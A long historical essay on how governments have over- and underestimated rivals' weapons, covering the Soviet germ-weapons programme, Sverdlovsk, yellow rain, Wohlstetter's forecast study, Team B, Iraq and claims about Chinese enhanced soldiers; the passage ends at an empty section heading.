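Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it banned developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring germ weapons. But it allowed defensive research, and as Tucker and Zilinskas observe in *Assessing U.S. Proposals to Strengthen the Biological Weapons*, it had no formal measures for monitoring or enforcing compliance. This mattered more for germs than for most weapons, because aircraft and satellites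 could detect nuclear tests and missile launchers but not what people were growing inside a laboratory.

### The Soviet programme

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the Soviet programme in 2012. The military's records are still secret, so they relied on defectors, interviews with former scientists, and some Communist Party papers from the last years of the Soviet Union. They learned a lot from these sources about how the programme worked but little about how the generals meant to use the weapons.

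According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. It therefore cannot have started as a response to an American programme. After 1945 it drew on what Soviet troops had learned about Japan's Unit 731, and on two publications by Theodor Rosebury, a scientist from the American wartime programme. By the late 1960s it was producing few results.

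At the end of 1971 the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a new programme to genetically engineer germs for military use. The Ministry of Defence shared the work with the ministries of agriculture and health and with Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. Together they had 40 to 50 research and production sites and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were meant to begin mass production if a major war seemed near. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history, puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000.

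Cover stories hid the purpose of the work even from most of the people who did it. Local residents were told that an institute did civilian research, and many employees were told that it worked on defence against germ weapons. At one large institute, only 30 of 4,200 staff were cleared to know that the work was offensive, according to slides on the book from the University of Maryland (2013). Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only an infant could have failed to guess. When the Convention came into force, the party newspaper Pravda reported this but left out the treaty articles that said what was banned.

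The Soviet programme was in some ways less formidable than its size suggests. In 1990 its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified germs. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat deputy director who defected in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had planned to put germs on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that it had such warheads. Its bombers could have reached Alaska but not the rest of the United States, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

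Mikhail Gorbachev made large cuts in other weapons but did not end the programme. By November 1986 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, was discussing how to destroy the stockpiles while keeping the research. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a memo about germ weapons, which the National Security Archive has published in translation. Over the next fourteen months American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed.

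The two Western governments made these accusations in private because they wanted to settle the matter quietly and avoid weakening Gorbachev. Their claim was accurate about both what the Soviets could do and what they could not, yet it did not set off a race, because neither government revived its own germ weapons in response. They could safely hold back for the same reason that Nixon could safely act alone in 1969.

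Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered it to end. That autumn the United States and Britain said it was still going on. Inspectors visited some sites over the next two years, but Russia had still not let any into the three main military laboratories when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

### False reports of an American programme

Scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories had to attend briefings by the KGB, the security police, who told them that the United States was making germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same, but gave no evidence. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that some of the scientists found the briefings crude, but he thinks military scientists and planners may have believed them. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American facilities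 and complained that the visit was superficial. Zaikov still wrote in a 1990 memo that the Americans had a programme too.

American agencies may have encouraged this belief. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research, in order to mislead Soviet scientists about which weapons the United States was working on. After Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the agents also claimed that a secret American germ weapons programme was continuing.

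The former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff brought the story to wider attention in *Polyakov's Run* (2000). It describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the Americans, passed on false reports of this kind, as did other sources. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the messages only in early 1971. The operation ended in mid-1971, a few months before the Soviet decision to expand.

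Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Convention. He had found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen, and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it.

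That silence is weak evidence, because the papers begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, and few people would have known what a spy had reported. The false reports came early enough that they could have influenced the decision. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to suspect the United States. Garthoff found an index entry for a Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American programme, which was real at the time. The deception probably strengthened an existing suspicion.

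It is harder to say who sincerely held the suspicion. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew from raw reports that the United States had closed its programme. This is an assumption, and it is less secure because the deception sent false reports to Soviet military intelligence. Moscow certainly made other accusations that it had no reason to believe. From 1949 it accused the United States of using germ weapons in dozens of places, and in 1987 and 1988 it was still spreading the story that Americans had created AIDS.

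### The generals and the molecular biologists

The Soviet programme also had supporters at home who stood to gain from it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a politically ambitious chemist, advised the Politburo on science. Soviet biology was far behind the West, largely because until 1964 the state had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money for molecular biology, and in 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that national defence required its new techniques. Pasechnik had heard of the memorandum only from friends at the Academy of Sciences.

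People who knew Ovchinnikov remember him saying that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had no personal interest in germ warfare. Warning that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new germs was the best way to get funding for his field.

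General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military side of the programme since the 1950s, did believe in the weapons. Some of his colleagues thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Nixon's decision seemed to support that view. Zilinskas suggests that Smirnov replied by claiming that the Americans had only moved their programme into companies and universities. There is no record of Smirnov saying this, though it would have suited him, because his opponents had a good argument for closing his programme if the Americans had really stopped.

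He could also have pointed to American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article on "ethnic weapons", engineered to affect only some races. In the Soviet Union such an article would normally have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers would have taken it as a sign of American plans. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defence, so few people outside the ministry were in a position to object.

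Soviet leaders may also have seen the American withdrawal as a chance to get ahead. If so, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information about American restraint would not have changed their decision. It fits this reading that the Soviet programme continued for two decades even though Soviet intelligence never found a secret American one. The belief that the Americans were cheating probably made the programme easier to justify, but its growth owed more to the ambitions of Smirnov and Ovchinnikov.

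### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported an accident with germs. The CIA had suspected a germ-warfare site in the city, but at first it said there was not enough evidence to blame the deaths on illegal weapons. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the analysts found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and of a visit by the defence minister.

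In March 1980 the United States asked the Soviet government to explain the anthrax outbreak. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. This was somewhat plausible, since anthrax had been common among livestock in the region since before the revolution. The official Soviet news agency accused the Americans of using the outbreak to speed up the arms race.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine its evidence. He was sceptical because most of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. American analysts believed that people who breathed in anthrax fell ill within days, but the deaths had gone on for nearly two months. To explain the later deaths, the analysts supposed that those victims had eaten contaminated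 meat, but Meselson saw no evidence of that.

He was right about the weakness but wrong about the cause of the outbreak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their explanation, although the Soviet government had still not allowed independent scientists into the city.

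Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was correct, and in May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and that September the chairman of his disarmament committee expressed doubt about this explanation.

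Meselson took a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team used a government list of the dead, drawn up to compensate their families, along with gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

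Investigators were able to map where 66 of the victims had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month. The first people fell ill two days later.

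"This is definitive proof," Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994). The team had also solved the puzzle about timing, using old experiments on monkeys that showed anthrax spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before causing illness. A single release could therefore account for all the deaths.

The American claim was reasonable by early 1980 and right on the main point. It was wrong about the contaminated meat, and early reports of a thousand deaths were far too high. The 1994 study left open what the base had been doing, since the Convention permitted defensive research. Meselson and colleagues thought the release might have been small enough to have come from such research. American weapons specialists disagreed, and Alibek said the base had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. Zilinskas's account of the base supports them. In 1998, a Russian general was still denying that the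 military had caused the outbreak.

### Yellow rain

Scientists distrusted the American account of Sverdlovsk partly because another accusation by the same intelligence agencies was being discredited. On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, said in West Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using lethal chemical weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. He said the United States now had physical evidence from Southeast Asia, in the form of poisons that mould normally produces.

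Most of the reported victims were Hmong, a people from the highlands of Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight communist forces during the Vietnam War. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) lists 260 reported attacks and at least 6,500 reported deaths in Laos up to December 1981, and 124 reported attacks and 981 reported deaths in Cambodia. Refugees most often described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft and sounded like rain on the roofs. They gave officials leaves and bark with yellow spots, and laboratories working for the American government reported finding the mould poisons in some samples.

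In January 1982 a British government scientist examined one of the samples under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries then examined at least 100 samples and found the same thing in every one. That November American officials, one of whom called the substance a "very clever, clever mixture", said the Soviets had added the pollen to help the poison stay in the body.

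Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen in the spots came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and that no two spots contained the same mixture. A weapon made in a Soviet factory would have been more uniform. Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, heard a description of the spots and said they were bee faeces.

Nobody knew whether the bees ever produced enough at once to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert went to Thailand to find out. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes a swarm that flew too high to see easily and covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. An American government team went to check in April, and a similar shower fell on its doctor and interpreter. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee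 droppings as the poison when the investigators showed them spotted leaves. Villagers in eastern China had made the same mistake in 1976.

Meselson and Robinson also report that the American interviewers used unreliable methods, and that more careful tests did not confirm the findings of mould poisons. Nearly all the Laotian accounts came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong army. Meselson told The Harvard Crimson in *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* that by 1984 nobody had found a shell or bomb containing the poisons. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet programme never produced them.

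Bee droppings do not account for everything the refugees described. Some spoke of smoke in other colours, and many described bleeding, blisters and deaths. Meselson and Robinson attribute these accounts to disease, explosions, and smoke or riot-control munitions, all of which were present in the war zone. Tucker still considered the affair a mystery in 2001, and some writers on the Hmong want further investigation. Communist forces did attack Hmong villages from the air, so the refugees had good reason to fear aircraft. Some attacks may have involved a chemical weapon, but the charge about yellow rain was almost certainly false.

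The American government did not withdraw its "yellow rain" charge against the Soviet Union. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) note in *Yellow Rain* that presidential reports to Congress on Soviet treaty violations repeated the charge from 1984 to 1987. It was still the official position in 2001. Officials were right that the Soviet Union was violating the Convention, but it was doing so in its own laboratories.

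The yellow rain accusation came at a useful time for the Reagan administration, which was asking Congress to pay for the first new American chemical weapons since 1969. Supporters could argue that a country already poisoning villagers would not hesitate to use gas against NATO. It is unclear how much this helped, because they had another argument that did not depend on the accusation. Senior officials under President Carter already believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical weapons and would probably use them in a major war.

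Zilinskas thinks this belief came partly from Soviet deception meant to make Soviet forces look stronger than they were. After the Cold War a senior Soviet general said that gas had been a secondary weapon, intended only for retaliation, though he had an obvious reason to say so. Congress refused the money for three years and approved it in 1985, when the bee explanation was already well known. Production began in December 1987.

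## The dispute since 1974 over whether threat claims run high or low

By the early 1970s many American critics of the arms race saw the bomber gap and the missile gap as typical. They thought the Pentagon regularly exaggerated Soviet forces and that the exaggeration drove the race. In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned in 1959 that American bomber bases were vulnerable, tried to test the first claim by counting how many forecasts of Soviet forces had been too high.

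### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

Wohlstetter published his results in the journal Foreign Policy and defended them in a 1976 essay, which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*. He went through the annual reports that secretaries of defense gave Congress from 1962 to 1972 and collected every long-range forecast of Soviet bombers and missile launchers that he could compare with the forces in place by mid-1972. These official forecasts gave dates and numbers specific enough to test, and the secretaries used them to justify their budgets.

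In "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (1974), Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 US forecasts of Soviet strategic forces with the numbers the Soviets actually deployed. Each forecast had a low and a high figure. The low figure was never above the actual number, the midpoint was above it twice, and the high figure reached it only nine times. In January 1964 Robert McNamara told Congress that recent estimates of Soviet ICBMs had been consistently too high, which was true of the missile-gap estimates. But the midpoint of his own forecast for 1967 was 120 launchers too low.

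Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap partly explained why forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were too low. Analysts had also assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, and they kept assuming this after the Soviets began building many more. Even the Air Force adopted this view. Its forecasts were too high in 1961 and 1962, but by 1965 its highest long-range forecasts were too low, although it had as much reason as ever to present the threat as large.

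Michael Nacht, another defence scholar, compared predicted with actual totals and concluded that the forecasts had improved. Wohlstetter replied with an example in which a forecaster predicts every year that a rival will add 10 launchers, and every year the rival adds 100. After nine years the rival has 900. The forecaster then predicts a total of 910 and the actual total is 1,000, so the forecast looks 91 per cent accurate, though it is still off by 90 launchers, as it was in the first year. When Wohlstetter counted only the ICBM launchers that the Soviets had not yet begun to build, the forecasts averaged about a third of the real number, and they got worse with time.

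Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone complained that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, since nobody believed that the United States always overestimated the Soviet threat. Wohlstetter answered by quoting Stone, who had written that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat".

Critics argued more convincingly that his choice of period and weapons had produced the result. His count began in 1962, just after the agencies had corrected the missile gap. If he had started in 1956, he would have had to include the inflated forecasts behind both gaps. He also counted only offensive weapons. In February 1976 an internal CIA review, which Garthoff reprinted in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, examined the previous ten years of estimates. It confirmed that they had been too low on ICBM numbers, but found that they had been too high on Soviet missile defences.

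The 51 forecasts came from a few offices, covered overlapping years and shared one assumption about Soviet aims, so they are closer to a single mistake that officials repeated for a decade than to 51 independent tests. They refute the belief that American forecasts always ran high, but they do not show that forecasts usually ran low, and Wohlstetter himself warned against swinging to the opposite extreme.

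Wohlstetter also questioned whether high forecasts speed up a race. McNamara had argued against a large anti-missile defence, saying the Soviets would overwhelm it with more missiles. In that case, a bigger expected threat was a reason to build less. American strategic budgets and forces had been declining by Wohlstetter's main measures, which did not look like racing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American defence research organisation, still builds on his work to dispute that American weapons programmes provoke rivals into arming.

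### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles encouraged people who already thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet Union. In 1976 a board of outside advisers to the president arranged for three groups of outsiders to examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group on Soviet aims, which became known as Team B. Its members included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, who had directed the writing of NSC 68, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the arms control agency.

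The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) acknowledges that the organisers deliberately chose team members with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to find out whether one could make a good case that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates suggested, which is an easier question than which view the evidence favoured. They had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short.

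Team B argued that the CIA's analysts relied too much on photographs and intercepted signals and too little on what Soviet leaders wrote. As a result, the team said, analysts assumed that those leaders thought like Americans, an error it called "mirror-imaging". The team believed that Soviet leaders sought worldwide dominance, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and would not let treaties or a weak economy hold back their forces. It thought the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

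The specific warnings in Team B's 1976 report proved inaccurate. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B also thought Soviet scientists might find a way to detect American missile submarines without listening for them. It had no evidence that such a system was in use, found this "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviets were spending, and then suggested that they might have deployed one already. In an assessment from the early 1980s, also in Garthoff's collection, CIA analysts still judged that Soviet forces could not find submarines in the open ocean. They also found that civil defence could protect only about a tenth of city dwellers and that the rest would have to evacuate.

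Team B's claims about Soviet military spending and doctrine were better supported. A source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 put it at twice the American estimate, and the CIA had already begun to revise its figures. The later CIA assessment agreed that Soviet doctrine called for forces that could fight and win a war. But generals may plan to win a nuclear war if one comes without thinking it worth starting. Team B was wrong that a "large and expanding" economy would spare Soviet leaders hard choices, as growth fell to little more than 1 per cent a year in 1979 and 1980.

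The encyclopedia article *Team B* reports Garthoff's judgment that virtually all of the team's criticisms of the estimates proved wrong. It also quotes a writer who believes Russian sources have shown that the team was "fundamentally correct on all the key issues". Both judgments seem too sweeping. The team identified a real weakness in the estimates, since mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones, had contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s. But the team replaced that assumption with another about Soviet aims and bent the technical evidence to fit.

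In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that Team B had represented only one segment of opinion and had spent much of its effort attacking old estimates rather than writing alternatives. One-sided accounts of the team's work had also leaked to the press. But the committee agreed that the estimates needed improvement. The dispute has continued. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat and claims that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes.

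### The CIA's review of its own forecasts

In April 1989 the CIA compared three decades of its forecasts of Soviet intercontinental forces with what the Soviet Union had built. The review, which Garthoff also reprinted, supported neither side of the dispute. The estimates had been too high in the early 1960s and had missed the build-up later that decade. In the 1970s they were accurate on the number of missiles and bombers, largely because the U.S.-Soviet SALT agreements had set limits and analysts correctly assumed that Moscow would stay within them.

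In the mid-1970s, forecasts of total Soviet warheads were about right by luck, because two errors cancelled out. Analysts expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviets deployed, but they also expected the Soviets to introduce new missiles much faster than they did.

Every estimate from 1974 to 1986 greatly exaggerated how fast the Soviet Union would replace old weapons with new ones. In 1975 analysts predicted that it would replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. Of 17 weapons the agencies had forecast since 1970, ten entered service later than predicted, six on time and one early. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites projections that allowed for as many as 14,000 warheads on Soviet ICBMs by the mid-1980s, when the actual number was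 about 6,400.

| Forecasts made in | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–1957 | Soviet heavy bombers | Too high |
| 1957–1961 | Soviet ICBMs | Too high |
| 1957–1961 | Soviet medium-range missiles | Too low |
| 1962–1969 | Soviet ICBMs | Too low |
| Late 1960s | Soviet defences against missiles | Too high |
| 1970s | Soviet missiles and bombers, after SALT | About right |
| 1974–1986 | Speed of Soviet modernisation | Too high |
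| 1970s and 1980s | Soviet germ weapons | Too low |

Analysts often seem to have overcorrected for their last mistake. After overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, they forecast too few. When the Soviet Union then built missiles faster in the late 1960s, they based their forecasts on that pace, which it never matched again.

According to the review, new weapons arrived late partly because the Soviets had slowed certain programmes to comply with arms control agreements. Team B had thought they would comply only when it suited their goals. In the same years, the Soviets were secretly breaking the ban on germ weapons, so a general claim that Moscow did or did not respect treaties would have been wrong.

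### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

American analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons programs and then, within twelve years, overestimated them. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they generally thought that Iraq was five to ten years away from a nuclear weapon. After the war, international inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by several methods, including one that the Manhattan Project had used and other countries had long considered obsolete. Iraq had also started a crash effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began, and inspectors later identified more than twenty. Estimates of how close Iraq had come to a weapon still vary, but it was closer than the analysts had believed, and it was violating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

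Dick Cheney, who had been secretary of defense in 1991, recalled the earlier underestimate of Iraq's nuclear programme when he argued as vice-president in August 2002 that Saddam Hussein would soon have nuclear weapons. That October the intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. As with the Soviet missiles, an earlier error in one direction had made an error in the other easier to believe.

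The American government also claimed that Hussein was reckless enough to attack Americans whatever the consequences for himself. The evidence for this was weaker than the evidence about weapons. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann (2004) points out that the October 2002 estimate itself rated an unprovoked attack on the United States as unlikely. Two years earlier Condoleezza Rice, soon to be national security adviser, had written that Iraq could not use such weapons because the response would obliterate it. Hussein had used gas against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, but not against American troops in 1991, though he had chemical weapons then, so he evidently held back when he feared retaliation.

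### How an inflated claim survives debate

Some caution about a rival is normal, and Kaufmann proposes four signs that a claim has gone beyond it into threat inflation:

- It goes further than disinterested experts would find plausible.
- It assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- It holds reassuring evidence to a higher standard than alarming evidence.
- It is circular, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostile aims and its hostile aims from its weapons.

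By Kaufmann's tests, Team B inflated the Soviet threat too. It reviewed ten subjects and found that official estimates had understated the threat in every one, and its argument about submarine detection was close to circular. But Kaufmann offers no matching test for officials who play down a danger by assuming the best on every question.

Democracies should be good at rejecting inflated claims, since critics can examine them in public. One of the five reasons Kaufmann gives for why this failed over Iraq is that President Bush and his officials changed the question. While the debate was about whether Iraq could threaten its neighbours, most experts thought the United States could contain it. Once the question became whether Hussein might help terrorists attack American cities, people could support an invasion without changing their minds about containment.

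Officials also controlled the intelligence. They published part of the October estimate but held back forty caveats and dissents, including the State Department's doubts about the nuclear programme. The president's authority on security gave his claims more weight than outside analysis had. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did little to challenge those claims. More than 30 senators and 100 representatives attended hearings between July and October 2002, and none questioned what officials said about Hussein's intentions or the nuclear threat. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also left the public frightened. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 per cent in August 2002 to 66 per cent in March 2003.

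Kaufmann blames senior officials for the mistakes and clears the intelligence agencies, which is too generous to them. In 2005 a presidential commission found that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons, and it found no sign that political pressure had changed those judgments. Kaufmann's explanation better fits the claims about Hussein's intentions and supposed links with al-Qaeda, because on those subjects officials went well beyond what the agencies had told them.

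Other scholars dispute his account of why the debate failed. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor fear after the attacks can explain the failure. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* puts more weight on interest groups. A costly foreign policy brings large benefits to a few organisations, giving them good reason to exaggerate threats, but costs each taxpayer too little to provoke much opposition. This helps explain why fears outlast the dangers that caused them. The American germ weapons programme, for example, continued after the German threat had ended.

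### Why famous cases give no error rate

Historians do not choose cases at random, so adding up their cases cannot show how often such claims are false. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, for example, studies three episodes of threat inflation. That is a sensible way to learn how inflation works, but not how common it is.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose governments make 100 claims about rivals, of which 70 are about right, 20 are too high and 10 are too low. If historians write about seven of the accurate claims, ten of the high ones and eight of the low ones, their readers would see 18 errors in 25 cases, a rate of 72 per cent, when the true rate was 30 per cent. High claims would also seem only slightly more common than low ones, although there were twice as many.

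Even important, accurate estimates are easy to forget. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* that many officials who received intelligence on the Soviet Union's decline still believe nobody warned them. The documents show that the agencies did much better than these officials believe.

When a reader objected that the two cases in Haydn Belfield's essay, the German atomic bomb and the missile gap, did not establish a pattern, Belfield agreed that the essay would be inadequate as an argument for one. He acknowledged that he had not said what larger set of cases they came from and could fairly be accused of choosing them for their outcomes. He had wanted to give researchers a memorable example so that they would check whether they were really in a race. He did not know whether countries more often race by mistake or fail to race by mistake, and he hoped somebody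 would study it. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that relies on the same two cases cautions that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake.

Two cases are enough to support Belfield's warning, because they show that able people with good motives can be badly wrong about a rival. But a government cannot use them to estimate how likely the next warning about a rival is to be false.

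A study that could settle the dispute would have to list the claims before looking at how they turned out. Wohlstetter did this for one set of reports, and a larger set is now available because the CIA has systematically released its estimates on the Soviet Union. But those estimates cover only one government's view of one rival. A fair sample would also need other countries and technologies, reassuring claims as well as alarming ones, warnings that leaders rejected, and races that never began. It should count a mistake that analysts repeated for ten years as one episode rather than ten.

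It would also have to score claims about a rival's capabilities, its intentions and its limits, meaning what it refuses to do, separately. Wohlstetter and the CIA counted capabilities almost entirely, because satellites can photograph launchers. Neither count measures how often people are wrong about a rival's limits, the part of a recklessness claim that matters most for restraint.

Claims can also change the outcome that researchers later use to judge them. Garthoff complains in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* that American estimates hardly ever considered how far Soviet forces were a response to American ones. A false warning can come true if it prompts a buildup and the rival responds with its own, so researchers would need the rival's archives to find out what it was doing at the time of the claim.

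Closed archives bias the count toward threat claims that ran high. A false alarm usually comes to light when the feared weapons fail to appear, but a secret programme may stay largely hidden for many years, as the Soviet germ weapons programme did. Until it is discovered, a claim that the rival is showing restraint will look correct.

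## Enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons, 2015–2026

Most of the claims researchers have been able to score were about numbers of ships, bombers or missiles. On 3 December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, made one that was mainly about ethical limits. He wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had "conducted human testing" on members of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in the hope of giving them "biologically enhanced capabilities". Legal Insurrection's *DNI Ratcliffe* (2020) also quotes his next sentence, "There are no ethical boundaries to Beijing's pursuit of power."

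American officials had worried about this for at least five years. In December 2015 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, said that adversaries were pursuing "enhanced human operations" and that it "scares the crap out of us". He expected the United States to face a big decision about whether to do the same.

### What Ratcliffe's claim rested on

Ratcliffe cited American intelligence but did not describe the tests. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that follows the politics of genetics, he did not say what kind of enhancement he meant. NBC speculated that the enhancement might involve CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, and pointed to a 2019 paper by two American experts on China, Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick. Their paper found that Chinese military researchers were interested in gene editing, but it treated enhanced soldiers as a hypothetical possibility.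 Futurism, a technology news site, then reported that Ratcliffe had accused China of using CRISPR on its troops. Ratcliffe's sentence about the tests did not mention genes, though he talked about gene editing in a Fox News interview.

"Human testing" can mean many things. The US Air Force has given pilots amphetamines to keep them awake, and in 2019 a US Army study described what implants in soldiers' eyes, ears and brains might do by 2050. If Chinese doctors had tried a stimulant on willing soldiers, Ratcliffe's first sentence would be true, but such a test would not support his second. Judging what China refuses to do would require knowing how dangerous the tests were and whether the soldiers could say no.

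Later evidence is suggestive but falls well short of supporting his claim. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. It said they used biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but gave no details. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that scientists at the academy had put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny, hardy animal, into human embryonic stem cells to help them survive radiation. The experiment shows military interest in enhancement, but the scientists worked on cells in a dish and published the results.

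Ratcliffe had access to secret reports and may have had good evidence, but he also had reasons to make the claim strongly. President Trump had just lost an election, and Ratcliffe wanted the next administration and Congress to treat China as the main threat. He wrote that he had already shifted resources towards China within an intelligence budget of $85 billion. He became director of the CIA in 2025. The intelligence behind the article is still not public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether he was right about the tests. No set of tests could prove his broader claim about ethical boundaries, and China had just punished a scientist for crossing one.

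### He Jiankui and China's rules on gene editing

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him because the edits were risky, the girls could pass them on to their children, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection. The website Futurism later suggested that the Chinese government had probably supported the work, which made it seem relevant to Ratcliffe's claim about enhanced soldiers.

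Official Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised his own money and evaded supervision. Other reports found the names of government funding bodies in his documents, so the state's role is not entirely clear. But he was not working on soldiers or for the military. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court found that he had forged ethics papers and convicted him of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. He left prison in 2022.

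China's 2003 guidelines told researchers not to implant gene-edited embryos but set no criminal penalty, which is presumably why prosecutors relied on a law about unlicensed doctors. On 26 December 2020, about three weeks after Ratcliffe's article appeared, China's legislature made implanting such embryos a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. The government tightened ethical review of research on people in 2023 and published guidelines against clinical use of embryo editing in 2024. The United States has no such criminal law, but since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to implant gene-edited embryos.

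These rules show that China accepts at least one ethical limit on biotechnology. They are weaker evidence about its army, because the criminal law covers embryos and civilian regulators would have difficulty detecting a secret programme. The Soviet Union joined the ban on germ weapons while its military laboratories were breaking it.

### France and the American biotechnology commission

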